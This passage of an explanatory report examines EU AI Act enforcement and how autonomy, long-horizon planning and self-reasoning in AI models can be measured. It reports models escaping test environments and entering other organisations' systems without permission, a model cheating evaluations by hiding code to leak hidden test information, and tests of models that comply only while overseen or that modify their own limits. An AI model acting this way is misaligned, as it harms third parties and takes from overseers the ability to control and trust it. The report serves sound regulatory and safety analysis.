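| 91 | Request documents and information | Ask for the records of all 100 replication runs |
| 92 | Evaluate a model and demand access to it | Have its own experts repeat the test |
| 93 | Order a provider to comply, reduce risks, or restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Require stronger safeguards or stop EU sales |
| 101 | Impose fines | Penalise an inadequate assessment |

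The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could have to pay up to €600 million. Cornelißen points out that the Commission can also fine a company for refusing access to a model or for giving false, incomplete or misleading answers. The Commission usually holds a structured dialogue with the provider before ordering measures under Article 93, and the provider can use it to offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.

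Providers that have not signed the Code face the same powers and maximum fines, because these come from the Act. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers in the EU, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office expects providers to sign the Code or comply with its three chapters "another way". If this reading is right, the Code's chapters are in practice the benchmark for non-signatories too.

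The AI Office has limited staff for checking technical claims. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that its evaluation unit had 36 people just before the office's enforcement powers took effect. According to Mätzler, the office has since appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing and opened reporting channels for whistleblowers, members of the public and companies that build on the models.

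### Action up to December 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. Mätzler reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their duties under Article 55. In Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said the Commission mainly wanted to know how companies prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access external evaluators get and how companies monitor their models after release.

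The question about an AI stealing a model is close to the Code's concept of self-exfiltration, so the Commission asked about one of the concerns behind self-replication the first time it used its new powers. Some providers did not receive a request because the Commission was already in close contact with them. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a further request, and the company then risks a fine for failing to reply.

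Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic had meanwhile made the issue more urgent. During cybersecurity evaluations in July, OpenAI's models exploited vulnerabilities to leave test environments meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models (Faisal, *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic also disclosed that its models had got out of a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Yicai, *两家美国人工智能公司面临欧盟正式调查*, 2026).

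On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the Commission could restrict, withdraw "or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen notes that the Commission had not previously raised the possibility of a recall in connection with specific incidents. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In October the AI Office asked both companies for more information about the incidents.

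It is disputed whether the Act applies to these cases. In *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), Euronews asked whether it covers models that escape from a testing environment, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers contest its reach. This is presumably because the Act regulates models placed on the EU market, while these incidents happened during testing.

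Signatories may find this objection harder to make, because they have agreed to assess and mitigate risks throughout a model's life, including development before release. But the Code is voluntary and cannot extend the Act, so the Commission would still need to show a breach of the Act itself to impose a fine.

In early December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission could open formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic that month, though the decision might slip into January. Faisal writes that these would be the first formal cases under the Act's rules for general-purpose models. On 6 December, the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

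## What counts as operating autonomously?

The AI Act and the Code refer to autonomy in four main places, and the word does not mean the same thing in all of them. Nearly every AI product has enough autonomy to meet the Act's definition of an AI system, but a product that has a person approve everything it does could have almost no autonomy under one of the Code's entries.

### Four uses of the word

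Article 3(1) of the Act defines AI systems partly by their "varying levels of autonomy", which recital 12 explains as "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement", along with some ability to operate without human intervention. Under this criterion, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) exclude only systems that work solely under full manual control. A system that needs a person to type every input still qualifies if it generates the output by itself. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation of the Act.

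Recital 12 is the closest thing in the Act to a definition of item 5 in the Code, "capabilities to operate autonomously". But item 5 must require considerably more autonomy than Recital 12 does. Otherwise, every general-purpose model would meet it by writing a sentence that nobody had dictated, and the item would not help providers assess systemic risk.

Point (e) of Annex XIII treats autonomy as a matter of degree. It lists a model's "level of autonomy and scalability" under benchmarks and evaluations of its capabilities, but gives no scale or unit. It also lists the tools the model has access to, which depend on who sets it up.

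The Code distinguishes a model's ability to work alone (item 5) from the freedom people give it (the "degree of model autonomy" in Appendix 1.3.3). The European Commission's *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?* refers to both but does not explain how they are related.

Suppose a bank uses the coding agent from Aldermoor, the fictional company in the earlier example, to move its customer records to a new database. In Aldermoor's tests, the model completed similar jobs alone in six hours, but the bank requires an engineer to approve every command.

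| Text | Question | Answer for the bank's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Article 3(1) | Does the system produce output without full manual control? | Yes |
| Annex XIII, point (e) | How autonomous is the model, judging by evaluations of its capabilities? | Probably very, but there is no scale |
| Code, item 5 | Can the model work without people? | Yes, for hours |
| Code, Appendix 1.3.3 | How much freedom do people give it? | Very little |

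If the bank switched off the approval step, only the last answer would change.

### Scales of autonomy

Engineers have graded the autonomy of machines for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces the practice to Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for remotely controlling undersea equipment. It also cites the standard levels of driving automation as proof that such scales can support regulation. However, driving is a single activity, while a general-purpose model might both write software and answer customers' complaints, with a different amount of supervision for each.

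*Defining AI Agents* (2026) divides scales for AI agents into three groups, based on the agent's task performance, the agent's role or the user's role.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) presents the best-known scale based on the user's role. It defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is "designed to operate without user involvement", and illustrates its five levels with an agent that helps write a report on the economic impact of generative AI.

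| Level | User's role | How the agent helps with the report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans the work, and the agent suggests searches or summarises articles |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's share at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, but asks for the user's preferences and expertise |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when it needs something, such as a password or a sign-off |
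| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything, and the user can only read its logs or shut it down |

This scale fits the Code's "degree of model autonomy" well but item 5 poorly, because Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design decision that developers can make separately from capability. An agent that can only use a calculator would rank high if it ran all day without supervision, while a much more capable agent would rank low if it had to consult its user before each action.

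The definition of a "user" creates another problem for regulators because it includes other AI systems. An agent that gets every approval from a second AI could rank fairly low on autonomy even though no human is involved.

Agents at different levels can also carry similar risks. Feng and colleagues give the example of a Level 5 agent that can earn money by itself and a Level 4 agent that needs only a simple approval from its user to do the same.

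Even people who work with agents can find the levels hard to apply. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) reports that software developers in a pilot survey found them difficult and slow to interpret. The researchers switched to a plain five-point scale from close supervision to independent work.

The scale by Morris and colleagues grades the AI's role instead of the user's, which can cause confusion because the two scales share some labels. At Morris's second level, the AI is the "consultant" and takes a substantive role only when a person calls on it, while at Feng's third level the user is the consultant and the AI leads. A provider that told the AI Office its model worked "at consultant level" would have to explain whether it meant the AI's role or the user's.

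Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's scale is closer to item 5 because it is based on what a system can do. At its intermediate level, a system can perform most tasks independently but still relies on a person for critical decisions. Choosing the tasks is difficult because a model might handle most office work alone but very little laboratory work. People may also disagree about which decisions are critical.

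Feng and colleagues also propose a test they call an assisted evaluation. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a chosen pass mark, it tries again with a user who can give approvals, then with one who can also offer advice, and so on until it passes. The agent's level depends on the least help it needed.

For example, an agent might complete 55% of the tasks alone, 65% with approvals and 85% with advice. It would be at Level 3 with a pass mark of 80%, but at Level 5 with a pass mark of 50%. A result therefore means little unless the tester also reports the tasks and the pass mark.

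The test's inventors regard autonomy as a design decision, but the test largely measures how much help an agent needs, which seems to be what item 5 is about. It could be a useful starting point for providers, but it is only a proposal, and it could be expensive because placing an agent at Level 1 might take five rounds of testing.

### How much autonomy people give agents

Studies of agents in use mostly measure the Code's other sense of autonomy, the freedom that people grant.

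*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) placed 30 widely used agents on Feng's scale, using public documents and correspondence with developers. Most products covered several levels. ChatGPT Agent, for instance, ranged from Level 2 to Level 4 and asked for approval before sensitive steps such as paying for goods. Browser agents were at Levels 4 and 5, and users could not easily steer some of them once a task had begun. On business platforms, people were typically closely involved in designing an agent, but the finished agent then ran at Levels 3 to 5, often in response to an event such as a new email.

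Staufer and colleagues found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents. They found no documented stop option for four others, even though those agents acted autonomously. They did not test the products, so undocumented controls may exist.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the largest study of actual behaviour. The company analysed sessions in Claude Code, its coding agent, and 998,481 tool calls (single actions, such as running code or sending a message) by agents that customers had built on its models. For the Claude Code sessions, it measured how long the agent worked before it finished, asked a question or the user stopped it.

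The median length of these stretches was about 45 seconds. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one stretch in a thousand exceeded, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes. The rise was smooth, without jumps when new models came out. Anthropic takes this as a sign that the increase came not only from better models but also from users learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work.

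Users supervised the agent differently as they gained experience:

- People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, this had risen to over 40%.
- People with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, compared with about 9% for more experienced users.

Anthropic's explanation is that experienced users stop checking every step and instead watch for problems. This is plausible, but the company acknowledges that these users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks.

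Among customer-built agents, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. The true figures are probably lower, because Claude classified the calls and manual checks found that it sometimes reported human involvement where there was none.

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that would take a person nearly five hours, with a 50% success rate. As Anthropic notes, this figure measures how difficult the tasks are, not how long the model runs, so how much more autonomy models could handle is unknown.

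Wu and colleagues independently surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026, asking them to rate how much autonomy they gave agents in 11 activities. About half gave high autonomy for testing (53%) and documentation (51%), but only 34% did for planning. But the activity explained only 2.1% of the variation in ratings, while differences between developers explained 27.6%. The rest may reflect measurement error and individual developers' habits for particular activities. A provider can therefore infer little about how closely customers supervise a model from what they use it for.

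Requiring approval does not guarantee much supervision either. In the same survey, 64% of developers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, such as giving an agent access to the internet or letting it run destructive commands. Developers who reviewed the agent's code carefully were not significantly better at checking approval requests. Those who gave agents more autonomy also tended to check requests less. The respondents were volunteers, mostly in the United States, who described their own habits, so the exact percentages may not apply to developers in general.

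An experiment in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* gives more direct evidence. Human testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, which replaces manual approval with an automated check, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. About 110 commands, roughly one in ten, got past both the testers and auto mode.

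Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its product needs fewer interruptions, but the survey by Wu and colleagues also suggests that people often approve actions carelessly. This matters for companies that rely on approval as a safeguard. For example, when Aldermoor tests its rule that a human must approve any payment, it should measure how often its staff reject bad payments.

In February 2026, Claude Code asked users to approve each action by default. By August, auto mode was the default on most plans. The company could make this change without altering the model, and the change would still greatly increase autonomy in the Code of Practice's second sense.

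### Whether autonomy can be measured in a model

Anthropic describes autonomy as a characteristic of a deployment, not "a fixed property of a model or system". It depends on the model, the product and the user together. That description is right for the freedom people grant an agent, which nobody can measure by testing a model before release.

A model can have the ability to work alone even if no customer ever uses it. But a test can only measure that ability in a model combined with particular scaffolding, tools, permissions and computing power. A language model only produces outputs, and other software has to turn them into actions, return the results and prompt the model for the next step. If a model fails a six-hour task because this software loses track of earlier work, giving the software better memory might be enough for the model to succeed.

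In one of the Code's recitals, Samwald and colleagues write that the chapter is relevant only to models and not to AI systems. Providers should still consider, they add, how the surrounding system is built, which other programs might incorporate the model and how much computing power it will have when it runs, as far as these are "reasonably foreseeable". The glossary supports this approach by treating versions with access to different tools as versions of the same model.

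A sensible reading of item 5 is therefore that a model's capability to operate autonomously is the most it can do without people in any set-up the provider can reasonably foresee. On this reading, the bank's approval step does not reduce the capability of Aldermoor's model. If some customers were likely to remove the step, Aldermoor would have to test the agent without it, and could then count it as a safeguard where customers keep it.

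This makes autonomy measurable in principle, but the result still depends on what the provider foresees. The Code's rules on elicitation cover both the provider's plans for its own model and set-ups that it knows people use with similar models, unless it can rule out similar use of its own. A provider therefore cannot ignore a popular type of agent software just because a competitor's customers use it. Software that nobody has built yet is much harder to anticipate, especially if anyone can download and modify the model.

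According to Recital 111 of the Act, people may understand a model's full capabilities better once it is on the market. The Code therefore requires monitoring after release, and signatories that offer products based on their own model must monitor it as part of those products. Monitoring Claude Code in this way would show Anthropic how long the agent works and how often users step in.

Providers know much less about products that other companies build with their models. Anthropic says it has no reliable way to link separate requests from these customers into a single session, and a customer may have people review the model's work where Anthropic cannot see it. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that the Act tacitly assumes models and systems have clear boundaries when they are deployed, and that agents make this assumption less reliable. They also argue that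 agents widen the gaps in information between the companies that build models, those that build products and those that use them. The model's provider has to assess the risk from autonomy, but often only its customers know how much freedom the model has.

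## What counts as long-horizon planning?

A task requires planning when its steps depend on one another. An agent that moves a bank's customer records, for example, has to convert them to the new format before copying them, and check the copy before switching off the old database. An agent that renames 50,000 files may also work alone for hours, but it doesn't need to plan, because it can handle each file without thinking about the others.

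### What planning would have to include

Besides making a sequence of dependent steps, the agent must be able to adapt its plan to unexpected problems. If it discovers, most of the way through, that thousands of customers share an identification number, it has to work out which earlier steps this affects and change the remaining ones. It should also be able to plan in settings it has not met before. If it can plan only for databases, because its training data contained many similar jobs, it may be repeating a learned procedure. Shevlane and colleagues included all three elements in their 2023 description of long-horizon planning, but the Code includes none of them.

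"Long-horizon" is also ambiguous, because it could refer to the amount of work a plan involves or to the time it spans. An agent that orders stock, waits three months for delivery and then adjusts its prices might do only a few hours' work, but its plan has to stay coherent over those three months.

Item 7 of the Code groups planning with forecasting and strategising, but researchers test the three in different ways. They test forecasting by asking for the probabilities of future events and scoring the answers once the outcomes are known, so the forecaster does not have to act. Strategising involves other parties who respond, so researchers can test it in games, negotiations or simulated markets. A test of planning needs a task with many connected steps and a way to tell whether the model reached the goal.

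### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of how well models handle long tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) describes its three-step method.

METR first measures how long each task takes a person. It hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, and takes the geometric mean of the times for their successful attempts. The original 170 tasks ranged from one second to 30 hours. One of the shortest was picking out a particular type of file from four filenames (3 seconds). Longer ones included converting data between formats by inferring the rules from examples (56 minutes) and making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster (8 hours).

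Next, each model attempts every task about eight times, using scaffolding that gives it tools. A program scores each attempt, and METR converts the score to a success or a failure.

METR then fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

p = σ(β × (log h − log t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the chance of success, t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β determines how steeply p falls as tasks get longer. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel out and p is 50%.

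Suppose, to take an invented example, that the coding agent from Aldermoor has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6 per doubling of task length (so the logarithms are to base 2). To find its 80% horizon:

1. σ(x) equals 0.8 when x is the natural logarithm of 4, or about 1.39.
2. Dividing 1.39 by the slope of 0.6 gives about 2.3, so the task must be 2.3 doublings shorter than 16 hours.
3. Halving 16 hours 2.3 times gives about 3.2 hours.

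On the same curve, the agent has a 35% chance of completing a 32-hour task, and a 99% chance only on tasks shorter than five minutes. Customers who rely on the agent will care about the high success rates, but the low ones also matter for loss of control, because a model that can try many times needs to succeed only once.

The ratio between the two horizons is invented but realistic. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. METR does not report a 99% horizon, which would take many more very short tasks to measure.

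A model can reliably succeed at some tasks near the length of its 50% horizon and reliably fail at others. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. Its 50% horizon was around 2 hours 17 minutes at the time. Length therefore predicts the overall success rate much better than it predicts success on a particular task.

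### The measurements of 2026

METR expanded its set to 228 tasks in January 2026. The first three rows below come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). The last comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) by Cotra, who works at METR.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
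| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

The intervals widen because the best models complete nearly all the tasks, and a few failures give little information about where the curve crosses 50%. The January set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the times for the rest. In May, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

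Cheating caused a different problem in June, when METR (2026) began to measure OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The result depended heavily on how METR treated the model's attempts to exploit flaws in the tests. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests that would score it. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same basic scaffolding. Counting these attempts as failures shortens the measured horizon, although a scheme like this might itself take some planning.

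METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), presents a new round of evaluations with much longer tasks than before. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. However, most of the human completion times in the task set are estimates.

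Independent analysts have found the trend in METR's time horizons more reliable than the individual horizons. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exact, although that time may be based on a few attempts or a guess. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) added this uncertainty to the analysis. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a plausible systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

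This is a problem for a provider that wants to use the horizon as a threshold. If Aldermoor set a systemic risk tier at 24 hours, its agent's measured horizon of 16 hours would be below the tier, but with an error of that size the true figure could be anywhere from 7 to 37 hours.

Multiplying the horizon by ten does not always represent the same amount of progress either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes were almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

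### Does a long task require planning?

A task can take a person many hours for reasons other than planning, such as unfamiliar tools or a lot of typing. METR replies that it counts only coherent pieces of work that can't be trivially split up. By its definition, solving 1,000 one-hour maths problems is a one-hour task done 1,000 times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only given the earlier attempts.

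This reply deals with sheer volume, but the score still combines planning with other skills. Kwa and colleagues attribute the growth in horizons mainly to greater reliability, better reasoning, better use of tools and the ability to adapt to mistakes. Only the last is clearly part of planning. They also read a sample of failed attempts by two older models:

| Reason for failure | GPT-4 (31 failures) | o1 (32 failures) |
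|---|---|---|
| Poor planning or choice of tools | 4 | 6 |
| Mistakes in reasoning or mental arithmetic | 6 | 7 |
| Giving up too early | 8 | 16 |
| Repeating actions that had failed | 12 | 2 |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

The newer model, o1, was much less likely to repeat a failed action, which suggests it was better at revising its approach. But poor planning and poor choice of tools together caused fewer than half of each model's failures. The sample is small, and the proportions may be different for today's best models, which are far ahead of both.

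METR also says that agents can often write code in one go when people would develop it through trial and error. A task that requires a person to plan may therefore require less planning from a model.

A second objection is that nearly all the tasks involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR accepts this. When it later studied other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different horizons, and it expects horizons to vary by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work. A model's horizon on software tasks therefore cannot show that it plans well in new settings.

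The tasks are also cleaner than real work, with clear instructions and results that a program can check. Kwa and colleagues scored their longer tasks on 16 signs of "messiness", such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks than on cleaner ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. METR relies on the similar rate of improvement to defend the trend, but accepts that the horizon overstates what models can do in an ordinary job.

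Automatic scoring also overstates what agents can do. METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a test of agents on 18 real issues from two open-source software projects, each of which had taken the projects' own developers between 20 minutes and four hours. The agents did substantially worse when METR judged their work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

METR also times people who are new to each project. On a small set of METR's own coding issues, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. If that ratio held more widely, a task that METR rates at 16 hours might take an experienced insider one to three hours.

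Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that the gap with real work is much larger still. Naam used data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use agents to estimate 80% horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Extrapolations from METR's chart for comparable models were 33 and 41 times as long, or roughly nine and six hours. Naam derived these extrapolations from a separate index of AI capabilities, so they are not METR's own measurements. Naam also responds to the objection that employees may give agents impossible requests. Even if these problems account for most of the gap, a provider should not treat a benchmark horizon as the length of job its customers can safely hand over to an agent.

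METR's November update includes some open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design evaluations that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations good enough to use, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Faisal adds that METR nevertheless rated Anthropic's Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier. These tasks are closer to planning at the start of a project, when nobody has yet specified the steps or defined success. But there are few of them, and they depend on human judgement.

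### Simulated businesses

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) tests whether a model can stay on course over many small decisions by having it run a simulated vending machine business. The model orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee, and a single run can exceed 20 million tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Each decision is easy, but an early mistake, such as forgetting an order, can affect everything that follows.

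Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. But every model had runs that went badly wrong, for instance because it misread a delivery schedule, and the models rarely recovered. The failures were not clearly linked to when the model's working memory filled up, so a larger memory would not necessarily have prevented them.

Both models are about two years old, so their results are a poor guide to current agents. There was still some evidence of the same weakness in February 2026, when the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) said that leading systems struggled to recover from basic errors in longer workflows. Models have improved a great deal since then.

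The design remains useful because, unlike METR's horizon, it covers acting on a plan over months of simulated time, including periods when the model can only wait. But the setting is narrow, and a model could do well by learning how to run this one business.

### Research tasks inside OpenAI

OpenAI has published figures on work that its researchers actually delegate to agents. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the main results from the company's November report:

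| Time the task would take a person | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The 46% figure is for tasks that agents completed without anyone stepping in. These are real tasks, with the vague instructions and awkward software that METR's tasks mostly lack. But the mix of tasks changed during the year, so the improvement may be partly due to researchers learning which tasks to give to agents.

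Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. Monitoring can take a long time but little planning, because the agent mainly has to react when something goes wrong. Complex software needs more planning because it has many parts that must fit together. The difference is consistent with agents being weak at planning, although the coding tasks may have been harder in other ways.

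OpenAI's earlier report, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), shows that over the previous six months staff had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. If a researcher notices that an approach is failing and suggests another, the researcher has done the replanning. A provider that counted such a task as a success would overstate the model's ability to plan.

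OpenAI also sorted its agents' output by type of work and found that high-level planning made up a minimal share. This is weak evidence that the agents can't do such planning, because plans are much shorter than the code that carries them out. OpenAI also says that people still set its research priorities, so agents may rarely get the chance to plan at that level.

Anthropic uses a different measure, the share of its AI research and development work that Claude leads. Claude leads work when it completes most of a task from a broad prompt, under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. The measure is relevant to item 7 because a broad prompt leaves more of the planning to the model, but it relies partly on Claude's own ratings.

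Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that the research group Epoch AI tested six models on tasks from its own work, and that none met the standard it expects of employees. The six included the two models at the top of Epoch's index of general capabilities, so a high benchmark score did not guarantee work of a professional standard.

### Forecasting contests

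Forecasting has clearer results than planning because events eventually show which forecasts were right. In September 2026, AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a contest open to people and machines that no AI had won before, according to AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026).

A separate comparison on the same forecasting platform tested ten professional forecasters against the ten best bots on questions from May to August 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a statistical tie, with the professionals ahead by 0.26 points per question. The professionals had led by 20 points in spring 2025.

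On this evidence, the best AI systems are roughly as good as human experts at the forecasting in item 7. But the systems in the contest were complete systems, which may combine a model with news searches and other software. A provider would have to test its own model with similar tools before drawing a conclusion about it.

Good forecasting helps with planning because a planner has to predict what each step will lead to. But the contests do not test whether a model can use its predictions to choose a course of action, and they provide even less evidence about strategising.

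### What a provider could use as evidence for item 7

A provider could cite any of these results in a Model Report, but each covers only part of the item.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | The model can complete connected software tasks of a given difficulty | How much planning they took; other fields; vague goals; long waits |
| Simulated business | The model can keep to a goal through many dependent decisions | Unfamiliar settings; opponents, unless the simulation includes them |
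| Records of delegated work | The model can finish real tasks without help | Tasks that staff never delegate; work outside the company |
| Open-ended tasks with human judges | The model can decide what to do when nobody has specified the steps | Precise measurement; carrying out the plan |
| Forecasting contest | The model can predict events, given suitable tools | Making a plan and acting on it; strategising |

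The time horizon is probably the best starting point, because it has a published method and allows comparisons between models. A long horizon is good evidence that a model can complete long software tasks, including whatever planning they require. A short horizon is much weaker evidence that a model cannot plan, since it may have failed for other reasons, such as giving up too early.

A provider could test planning separately from the other skills with a fairly simple experiment. Suppose Aldermoor gives its agent 50 long tasks, first with only the goal and then with a step-by-step plan written by an engineer. If the agent completes 15 tasks alone and 35 with the plan, planning was probably the main obstacle. If it completes 15 both times, the problem is carrying out the steps.

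Aldermoor could then test replanning by changing something halfway through, such as withdrawing a tool the agent was relying on. It should also include tasks outside software, because a model that plans well only when writing code would have a much narrower capability than item 7 suggests.

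## What counts as self-reasoning?

Self-reasoning covers at least three abilities. A model can hold accurate information about itself, such as which company trained it. It can detect that it is being tested. It can also use either kind of information to reach a goal, for example by raising a limit on its own messages so that it can finish a long job.

None of these abilities requires consciousness. A spam filter separates advertisements from personal emails without experiencing anything, and a model could similarly separate tests from real requests by picking up patterns in the text. Researchers measure these abilities from a model's answers, actions or internal signals, so their results do not show whether a model has experiences.

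### Three definitions of the term

Neither of the Code's two examples of self-reasoning mentions a goal. Under Google DeepMind's definition, which Fronsdal and Lindner build on, an agent's knowledge about itself counts only if the agent applies it to reach a goal.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, also tests whether a model uses what it knows about itself. OpenAI's *o1 system card*, a 2024 report on the safety testing of its o1 models, defines self-reasoning as "applied self-awareness in an agentic setting". Apollo measured it with five tasks that an agent could complete only by modifying itself or a future copy of itself.

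Apollo tested self-knowledge separately by asking the model questions. It also ran 33 scenarios that combined self-reasoning with reasoning about other people's beliefs. In these scenarios, the model had to recognise that its aims differed from its developers' and follow the developers' wishes only while under oversight.

| Ability | The Code's item 8 | Google DeepMind's definition | Apollo's tests |
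|---|---|---|---|
| Knowing facts about itself | Counts, at least if the model reasons about them | Counts only if the model uses them | Separate category, "self-knowledge" |
| Recognising a test | Counts | Counts only if the model uses the knowledge | Relevant to the combined scenarios |
| Using such knowledge to reach a goal | Not required | Required | Required |

A result under one definition can therefore be poor evidence under another. Apollo rated a model "strong" in a category if it passed at least half the tasks at the hardest level, "moderate" if it did so only at the medium level, and "weak" if only at the easy level. It rated o1-preview strong in self-knowledge but only moderate in self-reasoning. GPT-4o was moderate in self-knowledge and weak in self-reasoning, as OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) had already reported. Apollo used basic agents and made only a modest effort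 to bring out their abilities, so the ratings may be too low even for these old models.

The first draft called item 8 "situational awareness", which covers a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances, whether or not the model uses that knowledge. For example, *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites research in which models could describe their own habits, such as making risky decisions, without being trained to describe them. Item 8 is still closer to situational awareness than to what Google DeepMind and Apollo call self-reasoning.

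### Fronsdal and Lindner's test

In December 2024, Fronsdal and Lindner published a set of tests for self-reasoning in agents. Each test gives the agent an ordinary task that it can do better, or can only complete, if it notices something about its own situation. The agent works in an isolated computer environment where it can run commands and read and edit files.

| Category | Ordinary task | What the agent has to notice |
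|---|---|---|
| Self-modification | Solve a long series of arithmetic problems | A configuration file limits how many messages it can send, and it can raise the limit |
| Tool improvement | Multiply large numbers with a calculator script | The script has a bug that gives obviously wrong answers |
| Knowledge seeking | Explore a file system before answering questions about it | What it does not yet know |
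| Social reasoning | Review other papers while trying to get its own accepted | Its reviews of others affect its own chances |

Fronsdal and Lindner varied the difficulty mainly through hints. At the easier levels of the calculator task, they mentioned in the instructions that the agent could modify the script. At the hardest level, they just told it to use the script. In the hardest self-modification tasks, a file in the environment also set rules for the new configuration, and breaking them shut the agent down.

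An agent might fail such a task because it can't do arithmetic or edit files, rather than because it lacks self-reasoning. Fronsdal and Lindner therefore added two kinds of control task. In the "base" version, the agent did only the ordinary task, with no obstacle to notice. In the "explicit" version, the agent started with instructions on exactly what to change, such as which setting to edit.

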